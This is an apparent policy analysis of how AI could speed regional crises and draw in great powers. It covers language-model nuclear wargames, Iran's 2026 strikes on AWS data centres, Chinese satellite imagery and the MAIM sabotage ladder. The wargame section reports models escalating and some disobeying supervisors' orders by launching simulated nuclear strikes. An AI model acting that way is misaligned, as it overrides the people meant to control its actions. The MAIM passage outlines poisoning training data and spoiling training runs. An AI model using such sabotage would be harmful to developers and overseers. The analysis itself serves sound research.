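Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* opens with a fictional war between the United States and China that lasts less than two hours and kills millions. Afterwards nobody on either side can explain what happened. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review of the book, quotes his warning that faster, AI-enhanced systems will probably leave less room to de-escalate. Each side has a reason to automate because it fears the other will. The National Security Commission on AI, an American advisory body, said that defending without AI against an enemy operating at machine speed was "an invitation to disaster".

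In a regional crisis, a patron has to intervene before its client and the client's enemy have done too much damage. Let D be the time a patron needs to learn of an attack, decide what it wants and reach the client's leaders. Let C be the time the two enemies take to exchange one round of attacks. The number of rounds they can fight before the patron intervenes is then roughly

D / C

Suppose, with invented figures, that the patron needs 12 hours to restrain anyone and each round of fighting takes six. The enemies fight two rounds before the patron can restrain them, or 12 if automated targeting cuts a round to one hour. AI might also shorten the patron's delay by helping analysts understand satellite images, but it can do little to speed up waking a president or persuading an angry prime minister to take a call. Even at the pace of the May 2025 crisis, Vance called Modi hours before India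 struck beside Pakistan's nuclear headquarters, and the call did not prevent the strike.

Automated cyber defence could spread a crisis even faster. Suppose a client state's system detects an intrusion and disables the computers it seems to come from. If those computers belong to the enemy's patron, or if hackers have taken over computers in a third country, the client has attacked another state before any official knows about it.

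AI Frontiers treats missiles as the greater concern. Nuclear powers have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming attack and decide how to respond. AI Frontiers argues that boost-glide weapons, which use AI-enabled navigation to manoeuvre on their way to a target, can cut this to less than ten minutes. Leaders under such pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear, and some of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban missile crisis came in its first days. The claim about warning time is somewhat too strong, because satellites that detect the heat of a launch can see a boost-glide missile take off as early as any other. The missile mainly reduces the time available to confirm where it is going.

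Faster weapons do not necessarily make leaders decide faster. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, according to AI Frontiers, American forces used AI to help strike more than 10,000 targets. The hunt for Iranian launchers still went on for months, although one military analysis called it a "90-second war". AI Frontiers found no link between AI and the decision to go to war. In May 2025, India and Pakistan did much of their fighting at night, which left the days for diplomacy. Automation would remove such pauses only if leaders let machines retaliate without their approval.

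A client state's leaders may be tempted to act quickly if they think waiting will cost them their aircraft or missiles. Vulnerable bombers created the same problem in the 1950s. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that AI's speed can be a weakness in a crisis, since leaders often need to slow events down until tempers cool. Speed is therefore most dangerous when the client's forces are easy to destroy. A patron could reduce the danger by helping to protect those forces, although the client might then feel safer starting a fight.

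### Intelligence that ties a patron to an attack

A crisis could also spread when a patron gives its client live information, as India alleges China did for Pakistan in May 2025. The patron's satellites could photograph the battlefield several times a day, and its software could pick out aircraft, radars and launchers, rank them and send their positions to the client's missile crews. In the past, a patron would usually have sent a written assessment for the client's officers to study. With an automated feed, the patron's own systems help choose targets shortly before the client fires.

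The client's enemy then has a reason to target the patron's data centres as well as its satellites. If each great power ran such a feed for its own partner, either could protect that partner by covertly sabotaging the other's system. Such sabotage is the third degree of an AI confrontation. This path to a clash between Washington and Beijing is the most direct of those proposed, because it does not require anyone to make a mistake or believe a lie.

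The evidence for this is much weaker than the reasoning. India has not proved its allegation, let alone that AI was involved. The war in Ukraine suggests that states can tolerate a good deal of this kind of help to their opponents. The United States gave Ukraine intelligence for years after Russia's 2022 invasion, and Russia did not openly attack American forces in response.

Supplying intelligence also gives a patron more control than supplying weapons, because it can stop a data feed within hours but cannot take back a fighter jet it sold five years ago. Washington suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025 while pressing it to negotiate. But a client that is cut off in the middle of a battle may lose, and in 1973 Kissinger and Schlesinger would not even halt the airlift to Israel to make it observe a ceasefire.

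Governments also do not always control the satellite services used in a crisis. According to Arms Control Today, Elon Musk changed the operation of Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, apparently in response to a Russian nuclear threat. Chinese companies distribute satellite images, including images of American bases, which makes it harder to tell whether Beijing is helping a client or a company is acting for itself.

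### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces have begun to use language models for planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American military contracts with Scale AI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. One project, Thunderforge, is meant to draft operations plans for the American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific, under human oversight. A model used this way could affect which options reach a president during a regional crisis, even if it had no authority to choose among them.

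*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes a 2024 experiment in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play eight countries in a 14-day crisis. The models chose from 27 actions, and all five were prone to sudden escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that these models chose peaceful actions more often than escalation and rarely launched nuclear attacks. It also describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some of which disobeyed their supervisors' orders by launching nuclear strikes.

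The best-known recent experiment produced much more nuclear use. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. The 21 games included six between each pair of models and one in which each model played itself. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. They then simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack, and could depart from what they had announced. Once a player reached nuclear threats, there was a 5% to 15% chance each time that an accident would make its action more severe, and the opponent would not know it was an accident.

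At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for military targets, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times accidents pushed GPT-5.2's lesser nuclear choices to that level. Nuclear threats and attacks made the opponent step back only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

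The scoring explains part of this. The player that chose the more severe action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats to destroy cities counted for much less until someone had used a tactical nuclear weapon, so the rules rewarded using one. Some of the instructions were also alarming. In one scenario, both leaders were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. Twenty-one games under these rules cannot reliably show how often a model would recommend using nuclear weapons in a real crisis.

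GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. This could matter in a regional crisis, because patrons and mediators often set deadlines for a ceasefire or withdrawal. But the timed games also had more threatening scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects.

A much larger study found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put questions about nuclear policy to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. About half of its 151 scenarios concerned a crisis, in which a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers to these scenarios. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the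 model.

The gap between 2% and 95% looks larger than it is, because Payne's figure counts games and Jensen and colleagues count single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, the chance of at least one in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

Counting games instead of decisions could therefore explain up to about half of Payne's figure. The rest probably comes from the rules and from two armed opponents provoking each other over many turns. AI Frontiers repeats a common misreading when it says that the models reached for nuclear weapons 95% of the time.

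Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were unreliable. When they asked each question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know that a second attempt might produce the opposite recommendation. The advice also varied by country. Models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in about 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States, and India's rate was also among the lowest. Some of this difference may reflect real policy, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional invasion.

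The language an AI model reasons in can change its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues gave nine models a game in which one country could win at once by launching a nuclear weapon at a rival that had none. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use and took part only when the researchers described the decision as a move in an academic game.

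### Did allies or third parties take part?

Neither of the two main nuclear studies from 2026 tests whether a client can draw in its patron. In Payne's games, allies appeared only in the written scenarios. In one, three allies would reconsider their security ties if the leader backed down. In that scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Jensen and colleagues left current alliances out of their scenarios so they could put different countries in the same situation, and their models had no option to consult an ally.

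Other experiments included more countries. Rivera and colleagues simulated eight. Drinkall ran 90 simulations in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played six fictional nations, some of them third parties to the conflict. Drinkall studied how the models chose targets, and found that all three attacked civilian ones and tolerated more civilian harm as the crisis went on.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to an alliance crisis. It compared six models with American university students in four simulations, one of which included players for the United States, China, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The models matched the students' choices 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16% to 33% in the second. Escalation in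 these games was therefore not unique to AI, although students choosing from a short menu of actions are a poor substitute for experienced officials. An older study, cited by Payne, found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play 3,604 games about American pressure on Denmark over Greenland. The players were the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Canada and Russia. Every model escalated more when the scenario emphasised possible American coercion, and stressing Greenland's right to self-determination sharply reduced escalation in the English-language games. The experiment includes both an ally and an outside rival, but it studies a patron pressuring its ally, which is nearly the reverse of entrapment. A direct test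 of entrapment would need two clients and two patrons, and would vary the patrons' commitments from game to game to show whether a firmer promise made the client bolder.

Governments can learn something from these games about a model they plan to use, provided that the games test the same version with the same instructions. The games are much weaker evidence of how governments themselves would behave. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) explicitly avoids claiming that models mirror human leaders or states. Payne suggests models may lack the fear of nuclear war that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, but he also notes that there are only 80 years of evidence about how people behave with nuclear weapons. Newer models have replaced the ones he tested, as he expected.

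### Are people still the likelier cause?

AI Frontiers argues that political leaders would never let a machine make the most important decision of their lives. An American law calls for a human role in nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests that China's military had published found none for nuclear decision-making. This is good evidence that governments do not intend to let AI launch nuclear weapons, but weaker evidence about the advice officials will use in a regional crisis, where the first choices concern air strikes, cyberattacks and help for an ally.

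AI could also help people avoid mistakes. It might combine reports from several sensors to rule out a false alarm, or compare an image with older ones to expose a forgery. It might help investigators trace an attack, although a mistaken attribution that comes quickly and looks precise could be worse than none. Johnson accepts that AI could strengthen nuclear command systems while giving attackers new ways to interfere with them. So far, the case that AI would improve warning, detection and attribution rests more on argument than on evidence from real crises. Fact-checkers exposed the Chaudhry video within about a day and asked a human forensic expert to confirm their finding, but newspapers had already published the false story.

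A patron could use these tools better than most clients because it usually has more satellites and analysts. If a false image of moving missiles appeared during a South Asian crisis, Washington or Beijing could quickly show its partner a genuine image. This would help only if the partner trusted it, and Indian leaders might doubt an American image that supported a ceasefire Washington wanted.

The history of catalytic escalation somewhat supports the view that people are the more likely cause. Kissinger misread a genuine Chinese request for a meeting in 1971, and the American alert of 1973 followed a genuine letter from Brezhnev and accurate reports about Soviet troops. With better images and faster analysis, American officials in 1973 might have seen that the troops were not boarding their aircraft and thought a worldwide alert less necessary. But they would still have had to ask Brezhnev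 what he meant by "appropriate steps" in his letter.

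## What happened after Iran struck American-run data centres in 2026?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and their opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Before sunrise the next day, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning. These were the first known air attacks on commercial cloud data centres.

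The strikes resemble the earlier example of a missile hitting a data centre in a small state, except that they could not draw in the United States, which had helped start the war and was already fighting Iran. The UAE and Bahrain were closer to being entrapped, because Iran was firing at neighbours that hosted American forces. The strikes could still have set the United States against China, because China bought most of Iran's exported oil before the war and did not want the Iranian government to fall.

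### What failed, and for how long

Within two days, AWS said that the strikes had damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and that water used to fight fires had caused further damage in some places, according to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026). Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. AWS advised customers to move their work to data centres elsewhere.

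AWS groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three availability zones. The zones are far enough apart that a fire should not spread from one to another, but they are all within 100 kilometres of each other so that one can quickly take over another's work. This protects well against accidents. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three zones has a 1% chance of failing in a given week. If the failures are independent, two or more zones will fail in the same week only about 0.03% of the time. But an enemy can deliberately hit two zones in one morning, so the failures would not be independent and the calculation would not apply.

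On 3 March AWS said that recovery in the UAE was progressing. In mid-September it told customers that it could not restore anything held only in one of the three UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several zones. Most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or copies, but those with no copy elsewhere lost their data permanently (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Chan had described the disruption in March as localised and limited. It did stay local, but it lasted at least six months.

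Accounts differ on what damaged the Bahrain site. AWS said a drone landed nearby. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from the British defence research institute RUSI, attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had targeted the site deliberately. All three may be partly right, since a drone that misses its target also lands nearby. AWS knows what broke but not where the drone was aimed, and Fars had a motive to present a near miss as a success. One near miss is a less likely explanation for the damage AWS reported in September, because availability zones are kilometres apart. Later attacks probably added to that damage.

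### Lists of targets

Iran first gave a military reason for the attacks. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the Iranian news agency Fars said the Bahrain strike was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The Revolutionary Guard, the branch of Iran's armed forces that runs most of its missiles and drones, claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

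The American military runs some intelligence work on AWS, including Anthropic's AI model Claude. AWS also hosts the Maven Smart System, software American forces use to find and choose targets. But AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim, and nobody has shown that any of this work ran in the buildings Iran hit. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether it did.

After the strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published the Guard's list of "legitimate targets", which included the offices and infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. A longer list followed on 31 March. IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* names all 18 companies on it, including Apple, Meta, Palantir and Nvidia. The Guard accused American technology and AI companies of helping to plan and track the assassination of Iranians. It said that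 from 8 p.m. Tehran time on 1 April, it would destroy a facility belonging to one of the listed companies for each new assassination. It told the companies' employees to leave their workplaces and people living within a kilometre to evacuate.

The second list fits the Guard's stated reason poorly. It includes the bank JP Morgan and the carmaker Tesla, which are unlikely to have designed assassinations, and the Emirati AI company G42. It omits Amazon, whose buildings Iran had already hit.

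The day after the deadline, fragments of an intercepted Iranian missile damaged the outside of an Oracle data facility in Dubai, according to the website Parameter. Oracle was on the list, but where debris lands is weak evidence of where the missile was heading. By then the UAE had intercepted more than 500 missiles and 2,100 drones, so some debris was bound to hit a technology company.

### The threat to Stargate UAE

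On 3 April an Iranian military spokesman, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, released a video that threatened Stargate UAE, an AI data centre in Abu Dhabi. The Next Web (2026) noted that it was the first time Iran had singled out the site by name. Stargate UAE is the first phase of a campus that G42 is building with American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. It should cost $30 billion and use one gigawatt of power, and the whole campus was to use five gigawatts.

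Zolfaghari said that if the United States carried out its threats against Iran's power plants, Iran would destroy power plants and communications technology in Israel, along with similar companies in the region that had American shareholders. According to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*, the video then cut to a satellite image of the construction site, captioned with the claim that nothing stayed hidden from Iran, "though hidden by Google".

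The location of the planned Stargate campus had not been public. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, confirmed from two sources that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had attacked during the war. The site was not hard to find, since the planned campus covers 26 square kilometres of mostly flat desert. Because it is near the base, an attack on the base could hit Stargate by accident, and Iran could plausibly claim that a deliberate attack on Stargate was an accident.

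A ceasefire began a few days later. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) argued that the Guard's target lists remained active during it, and that the threat was more than rhetoric because the Guard had already struck data centres. Iran did not attack Stargate that spring. The threat may have deterred Washington from bombing power plants, and the ceasefire may have protected the campus, but either government might have held back for other reasons.

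### Spreading out the campus

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. In September, six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans, and four of them said a network of data centres around the country would probably replace the single campus. The first phase would go ahead at the original site with some added protection. For the rest, officials were considering air defences, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it kept the project's details under review. Both accounts can be true, because the first phase could continue while planners revised the later ones.

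The case for spreading out is easiest to see with invented figures. Suppose air defences stop 95% of drones and Iran sends 20. If all 20 fly at one power station that supplies the whole campus, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If the campus is instead split into ten sites, each with its own power, and two drones fly at each, any one site has about a 10% chance of being hit. On average Iran would hit one site and the UAE would keep nine-tenths of its capacity. The calculation assumes that each site is as well defended as the single campus, which would take far more interceptors. The target is the power supply, and losing it can disable a data centre even if the servers are untouched. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, pointed out that knocking out some of the chillers can also take a data centre fully offline.

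Putting military data inside a mountain would also separate it from the data of banks and hospitals. Iran would then have a weaker excuse for attacking civilian sites but a clearer military target.

American companies have not abandoned the Gulf, which still offers cheap energy and a great deal of money. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports that speakers at a June forum on Gulf investment said the major firms would not walk away from their investments. Such speakers have some incentive to be optimistic, but the UAE's interest in underground sites also suggests that the firms will stay, since the UAE would be unlikely to consider paying for such sites if it expected its partners to leave.

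### The threats of October and November

The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but it collapsed within days. RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says* reported that the two countries agreed later that month to stop attacking each other and to meet again. By mid-July, however, Iran was firing ballistic missiles at an American base in Jordan. In September, the United States rejected an Iranian proposal that resembled the June memorandum.

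On 11 October, Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026) reported a new threat from Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council. He said Iran would attack cables, data centres and AI facilities in the region if intense fighting resumed. Iranian state television treated this as a military plan. PressTV's *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026) presented American-owned sites and undersea cables as targets if the United States attacked again.

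Rezaei went further in a CNN interview broadcast on 30 November. Landymore (2026), in *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers*, quotes him as saying that "this time" Iran would also target AI data centres. Rezaei thereby conceded, as Landymore notes, that the sites hit in March were not AI data centres. He also predicted the "greatest economic crisis of the century" and said every American family would lose money, according to Cook (2026) in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*.

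Rezaei's prediction is not believable. Stephen N R (2026), in *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare*, points out that Rezaei offered no evidence for it and that the International Energy Agency expects the United States to have about half of the world's data centre market by 2030. He also notes that Gulf states have shown they can intercept missiles and drones. They did not stop the drones that hit AWS, however. Iran can disable a data centre in the Gulf, but that does not mean it can ruin the American economy.

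In early December the war continues at a lower intensity. Talks have stalled, the United States is blockading Iranian ports, and Iran is attacking ships near the Strait of Hormuz, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

### What did Iran want from the strikes?

RUSI offers three possible motives, which can overlap. Iran may have wanted to cause economic harm by scaring investors away from Gulf states that had promoted themselves as safe, and by hurting the technology companies that drive the American stock market. It may have wanted to damage American and Israeli military computing, or at least to learn whether it could. Or it may have wanted to disrupt daily life so that people in the Gulf felt the war.

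Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington, arguing that it turned hosting American data centres into a loyalty test for Gulf governments and then also put the centres to military use. The UAE did have to take sides, agreeing to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia's chips. The argument explains why the sites were attractive targets better than it explains what Iran expected to gain by hitting them.

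The evidence best fits the first, economic motive. Striking a data centre is a poor way to learn what it does, and a cloud provider can respond by moving military work to another country. The list of 31 March included companies with no obvious role in the fighting, and by November Rezaei was talking about American investments and hardly mentioned American targeting. Iran may have adopted the economic reason only after it saw how much attention the strikes received. The military reason had some basis, though, because American forces did use AI to choose thousands of targets in the war.

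Iran also chose American companies when it could have hit others. RUSI notes that Alibaba and other Chinese companies have a smaller but growing presence in the Gulf, and argues that an attack on any foreign firm's data centre could have frightened investors. Hitting American companies instead of Chinese ones hurt Americans more and avoided a quarrel with Beijing.

Iran's command was in disarray on 1 March, so a junior commander may have ordered the strikes. This matters for escalation, although RUSI regards it as largely irrelevant. Threatening Tehran cannot restrain an officer whom Tehran does not control, a problem Kennedy and Khrushchev both faced when Soviet officers shot down the U-2 over Cuba. But even if a junior commander started the strikes, the leadership had adopted the policy once the Guard claimed them and published target lists.

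### May an army attack a data centre that also serves civilians?

The usual test for a lawful target comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified it, but the test is widely accepted as binding on all states. The target must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage at the time. A data centre that an army runs for itself would normally pass this test, while one that serves only banks and shops would not. A dual-use centre, which serves both military and civilian users, can pass, but the attacker must also show that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage.

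Cloud computing makes each step harder. Outsiders cannot tell whose work is running in a building, because cloud companies do not name all their customers or say where they keep each customer's data, and the work may move between buildings. RUSI concludes that armies cannot reliably work out whether, or how far, an enemy is using a large commercial data centre. The 1977 protocol requires an attacker to presume that a building that normally serves civilians is civilian if there is doubt about its use. Iran said it struck the centres to identify their role, which comes close to admitting that it did not know what that role was.

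The second step is also a problem for Iran. If the American military can shift its work to Europe within hours, destroying a building in the UAE gives Iran little military advantage, while a local bank with no backup may lose everything. AI data centres may be different because advanced chips are scarce. An army that depends on one large cluster might be unable to move its work elsewhere, so destroying the cluster could bring a real military advantage. But to make a stronger case for that advantage, the attacker needs to know more about what the army does there.

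RUSI counts outages, lost data and damage to other essential services as civilian harm, along with deaths, and doubts that hosting some American or Israeli military work would have justified that harm. It is slightly too strict on attackers when it says the military benefit must exceed the civilian harm, because the protocol forbids only excessive harm.

On the evidence so far, the strikes of 1 March were probably unlawful, although proof that the data centres were running Maven or similar software would reopen the question. Rezaei's threat is harder to defend, because a fall in American share prices is not a military advantage. The United States is poorly placed to make this objection, since its military manual permits attacks on economic targets that sustain an enemy's war effort. Many other governments reject that view. RUSI adds that American and Israeli forces have attacked Iran's civilian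 and digital infrastructure, although that does not excuse Iran.

### Chinese satellite images

During the war, Washington quarrelled with Beijing over satellite images. American officials said that Chinese companies had published images of the region that helped Iran choose targets. One of those companies, MizarVision, uses AI to find and label aircraft, ships and other military equipment in the images. A raw image of an air base can take a trained analyst hours to interpret, while a labelled one shows at a glance which hangars are in use. This would help a country such as Iran that has few satellites and analysts of its own.

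There are good reasons to doubt that the published images helped Iran much. The Americans can also see anything posted online and move their aircraft in response. An image may be hours or days old by the time a company has processed and published it, which makes it useful against buildings but not against anything that moves. The availability of an image also does not show that Iran used it. Iran hardly needed China's help to find an AWS data centre, since these are very large buildings in fixed locations.

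Washington imposed sanctions over the imagery in May 2026. Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Beijing that month, which gave both governments a reason to keep the dispute small. On 1 June Changguang Satellite, a Chinese company under American sanctions, published overhead pictures of the headquarters of Nvidia and Apple in California. *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the company called them "routine satellite news". The choice of subject looks pointed, because Iran had used a satellite picture to threaten Stargate two months earlier. But the company threatened nobody, and anyone can find Apple's headquarters on a map, so the pictures seem more like a taunt than a warning from the Chinese government.

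On 17 July Iranian ballistic missiles hit Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan. One struck a building with American soldiers inside, killing three and wounding four. In September The Wall Street Journal reported that Iran had obtained high-resolution Chinese images of the base from before and after the attack, according to Зеркало.az's *Иран получил от Китая спутниковые снимки перед ударом по базе США* (2026). The Journal's sources considered this the strongest evidence so far that Chinese support for Iran had led to American deaths.

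The American officials who spoke to the newspaper did not name the companies or confirm that Beijing was directly involved in the attack. They had shown the images to Chinese officials, who disputed the accusation and asked for more evidence. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not address the allegation but said China's cooperation with Iran complied with international law. These details come from Monavista Daily's *КНР подозревают в передаче Ирану спутниковых снимков для удара по базе США* (2026), a Russian summary of the American report.

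This evidence is stronger than the evidence about MizarVision, because someone who has pictures of the same base from before and after an attack probably ordered them rather than finding them online. The earlier pictures could have helped Iran pick out the building, while the later ones could only have helped it assess the damage. There is still no proof that the Chinese government knew. A Chinese company might have sold the images through an intermediary, or Beijing might have arranged the sale while avoiding direct involvement.

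Iran also had other suppliers. SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) reported in September that Russian images were helping Iran target American bases. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reported that in November the United States asked private satellite companies to restrict their images of the Middle East because it feared Iran was using them to find American troops. If Iran could use images sold on the open market, cutting off every Chinese company would have made its targeting harder but not impossible.

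### What else did China do?

In public, China mostly called for the fighting to stop. It did so with Pakistan in July, and The Irish Times' *Iran says contacts with US over ending war continue* (2026) reported in early November that China and Russia had warned against renewed military action. A week later, American and Iranian officials were negotiating quietly, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026). China's warning may have encouraged them slightly, but Trump and Iran's leaders had stronger reasons to talk.

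There is no public sign that Chinese forces fought for Iran or that Chinese warships tried to break the American blockade. The lack of reports is fairly good evidence that neither happened, because a clash between the two navies would have been widely reported. It is much weaker evidence that China gave no quieter help, such as spare parts, dual-use electronics or a shared assessment of American movements.

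The blockade is probably a bigger test of China's restraint than the data-centre strikes were. China lost no computers in March, but a blockade of Iran's ports directly affects Chinese refineries and ships. An American crew could also attack a Chinese vessel by mistake, since crews can misidentify even their own side's aircraft. On 4 December an American F-16 pilot had to eject over the Strait of Hormuz, and the American military's preliminary finding was that another American aircraft had targeted the jet by mistake.

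### How far did the friction with China go?

The dispute between Washington and Beijing barely reached degree 1, sanctions, on the scale of an AI confrontation. The May sanctions punished companies over satellite images, and at least one of those companies was selling the output of an AI system. The sanctions did not involve chips or data centres. Someone who thinks the images mattered more than the AI labels could reasonably put the dispute at degree 0. No public evidence suggests that either government threatened the other's compute over the war, though covert sabotage could have happened without becoming public.

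The regional war caused this friction, so it counts as a small case of catalytic escalation, but the data-centre strikes contributed little or nothing to the friction. China was connected to the war through its role in intelligence. Washington complained about images of its bases, and would have done so even if Iran had never struck AWS.

The American response to the deaths in Jordan is more surprising. American officials came to believe that Chinese images had helped Iran kill three of their soldiers, but their only known response was to show the evidence to Chinese officials. This was probably easier because private companies were involved. Washington could punish the companies without accusing the Chinese state of an attack, and Beijing could deny responsibility without having to defend Iran's missiles. Uncertain attribution is usually dangerous in a crisis, but here it seems to have given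 both governments a way to avoid confrontation. The same uncertainty may also allow the supply of images to continue.

The March strikes were an easy test in other ways too. Iran hit ordinary cloud servers, AWS moved most of its customers elsewhere, and Stargate UAE, whose first 200 megawatts were due to start running in 2026, had not yet opened. If Iran carries out Rezaei's threat once that capacity is running, and investigators find that it used a Chinese company's images to target the chillers, Washington will have lost AI capacity it cannot easily replace and will be able to blame that company for part of the loss.

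## Could a strike on an ally's data centres set Washington against Beijing?

Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 did not cause an AI confrontation between the United States and China. For a future strike to cause one, a regional government or armed group would have to hit an ally's data centres, and the loss would have to matter to the AI race between the two powers. One of them would then have to blame or suspect the other and respond by acting against the other's AI.

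An attacker with a motive and a few long-range drones could hit an ally's data centre, but causing a loss that matters would be much harder. An American developer would have to lose chips it could not soon replace, doing work it could not soon move, at a time when a few months' delay might let a rival overtake it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute this year, and puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at almost three-quarters in May 2025. Most of the compute that American developers rely on is therefore at home, where few regional attackers could reach it.

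Washington might think that China carried out the strike or helped whoever did. Either way, the president would need a reason to retaliate against Chinese AI. Bombing the launch sites would be a more natural response, and sanctions would be safer. China's compute becomes an obvious target only if American leaders see the strike as a Chinese move in the AI race. The theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) gives them a reason to see it that way.

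### How MAIM is supposed to work

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed MAIM in a 2025 paper. Their argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A country that alone controlled it might develop weapons that could disarm its rivals, and a country that built it and lost control of it could endanger everyone. Either prospect gives rivals a reason to wreck the project before it succeeds. If every government knows this, none should try to race ahead alone.

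The paper describes a ladder of ways to stop a rival. The first step is espionage, to find out what the rival is building. The second is covert sabotage, such as an insider tampering with the training data or hackers spoiling a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that fails, a state can openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. The next step is physical strikes on data centres, which the paper describes as probably unnecessary, and the last is threats against things unrelated to AI.

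The idea of attacking data centres to stop dangerous AI is older than MAIM. In 2023 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang adapted the idea to rivals who would attack each other's data centres without a treaty to enforce.

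They also suggest how to keep sabotage from growing into a wider war. Governments should explain the ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a cooling system for the start of an invasion. They should leave ordinary commercial AI alone, allow some inspection of the largest data centres, and build those centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with many of their missile silos. This advice is hard to apply to data centres in allied countries. An attack on Stargate UAE, for instance, could look like an attack on the air base nearby.

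### Would the threats be believable?

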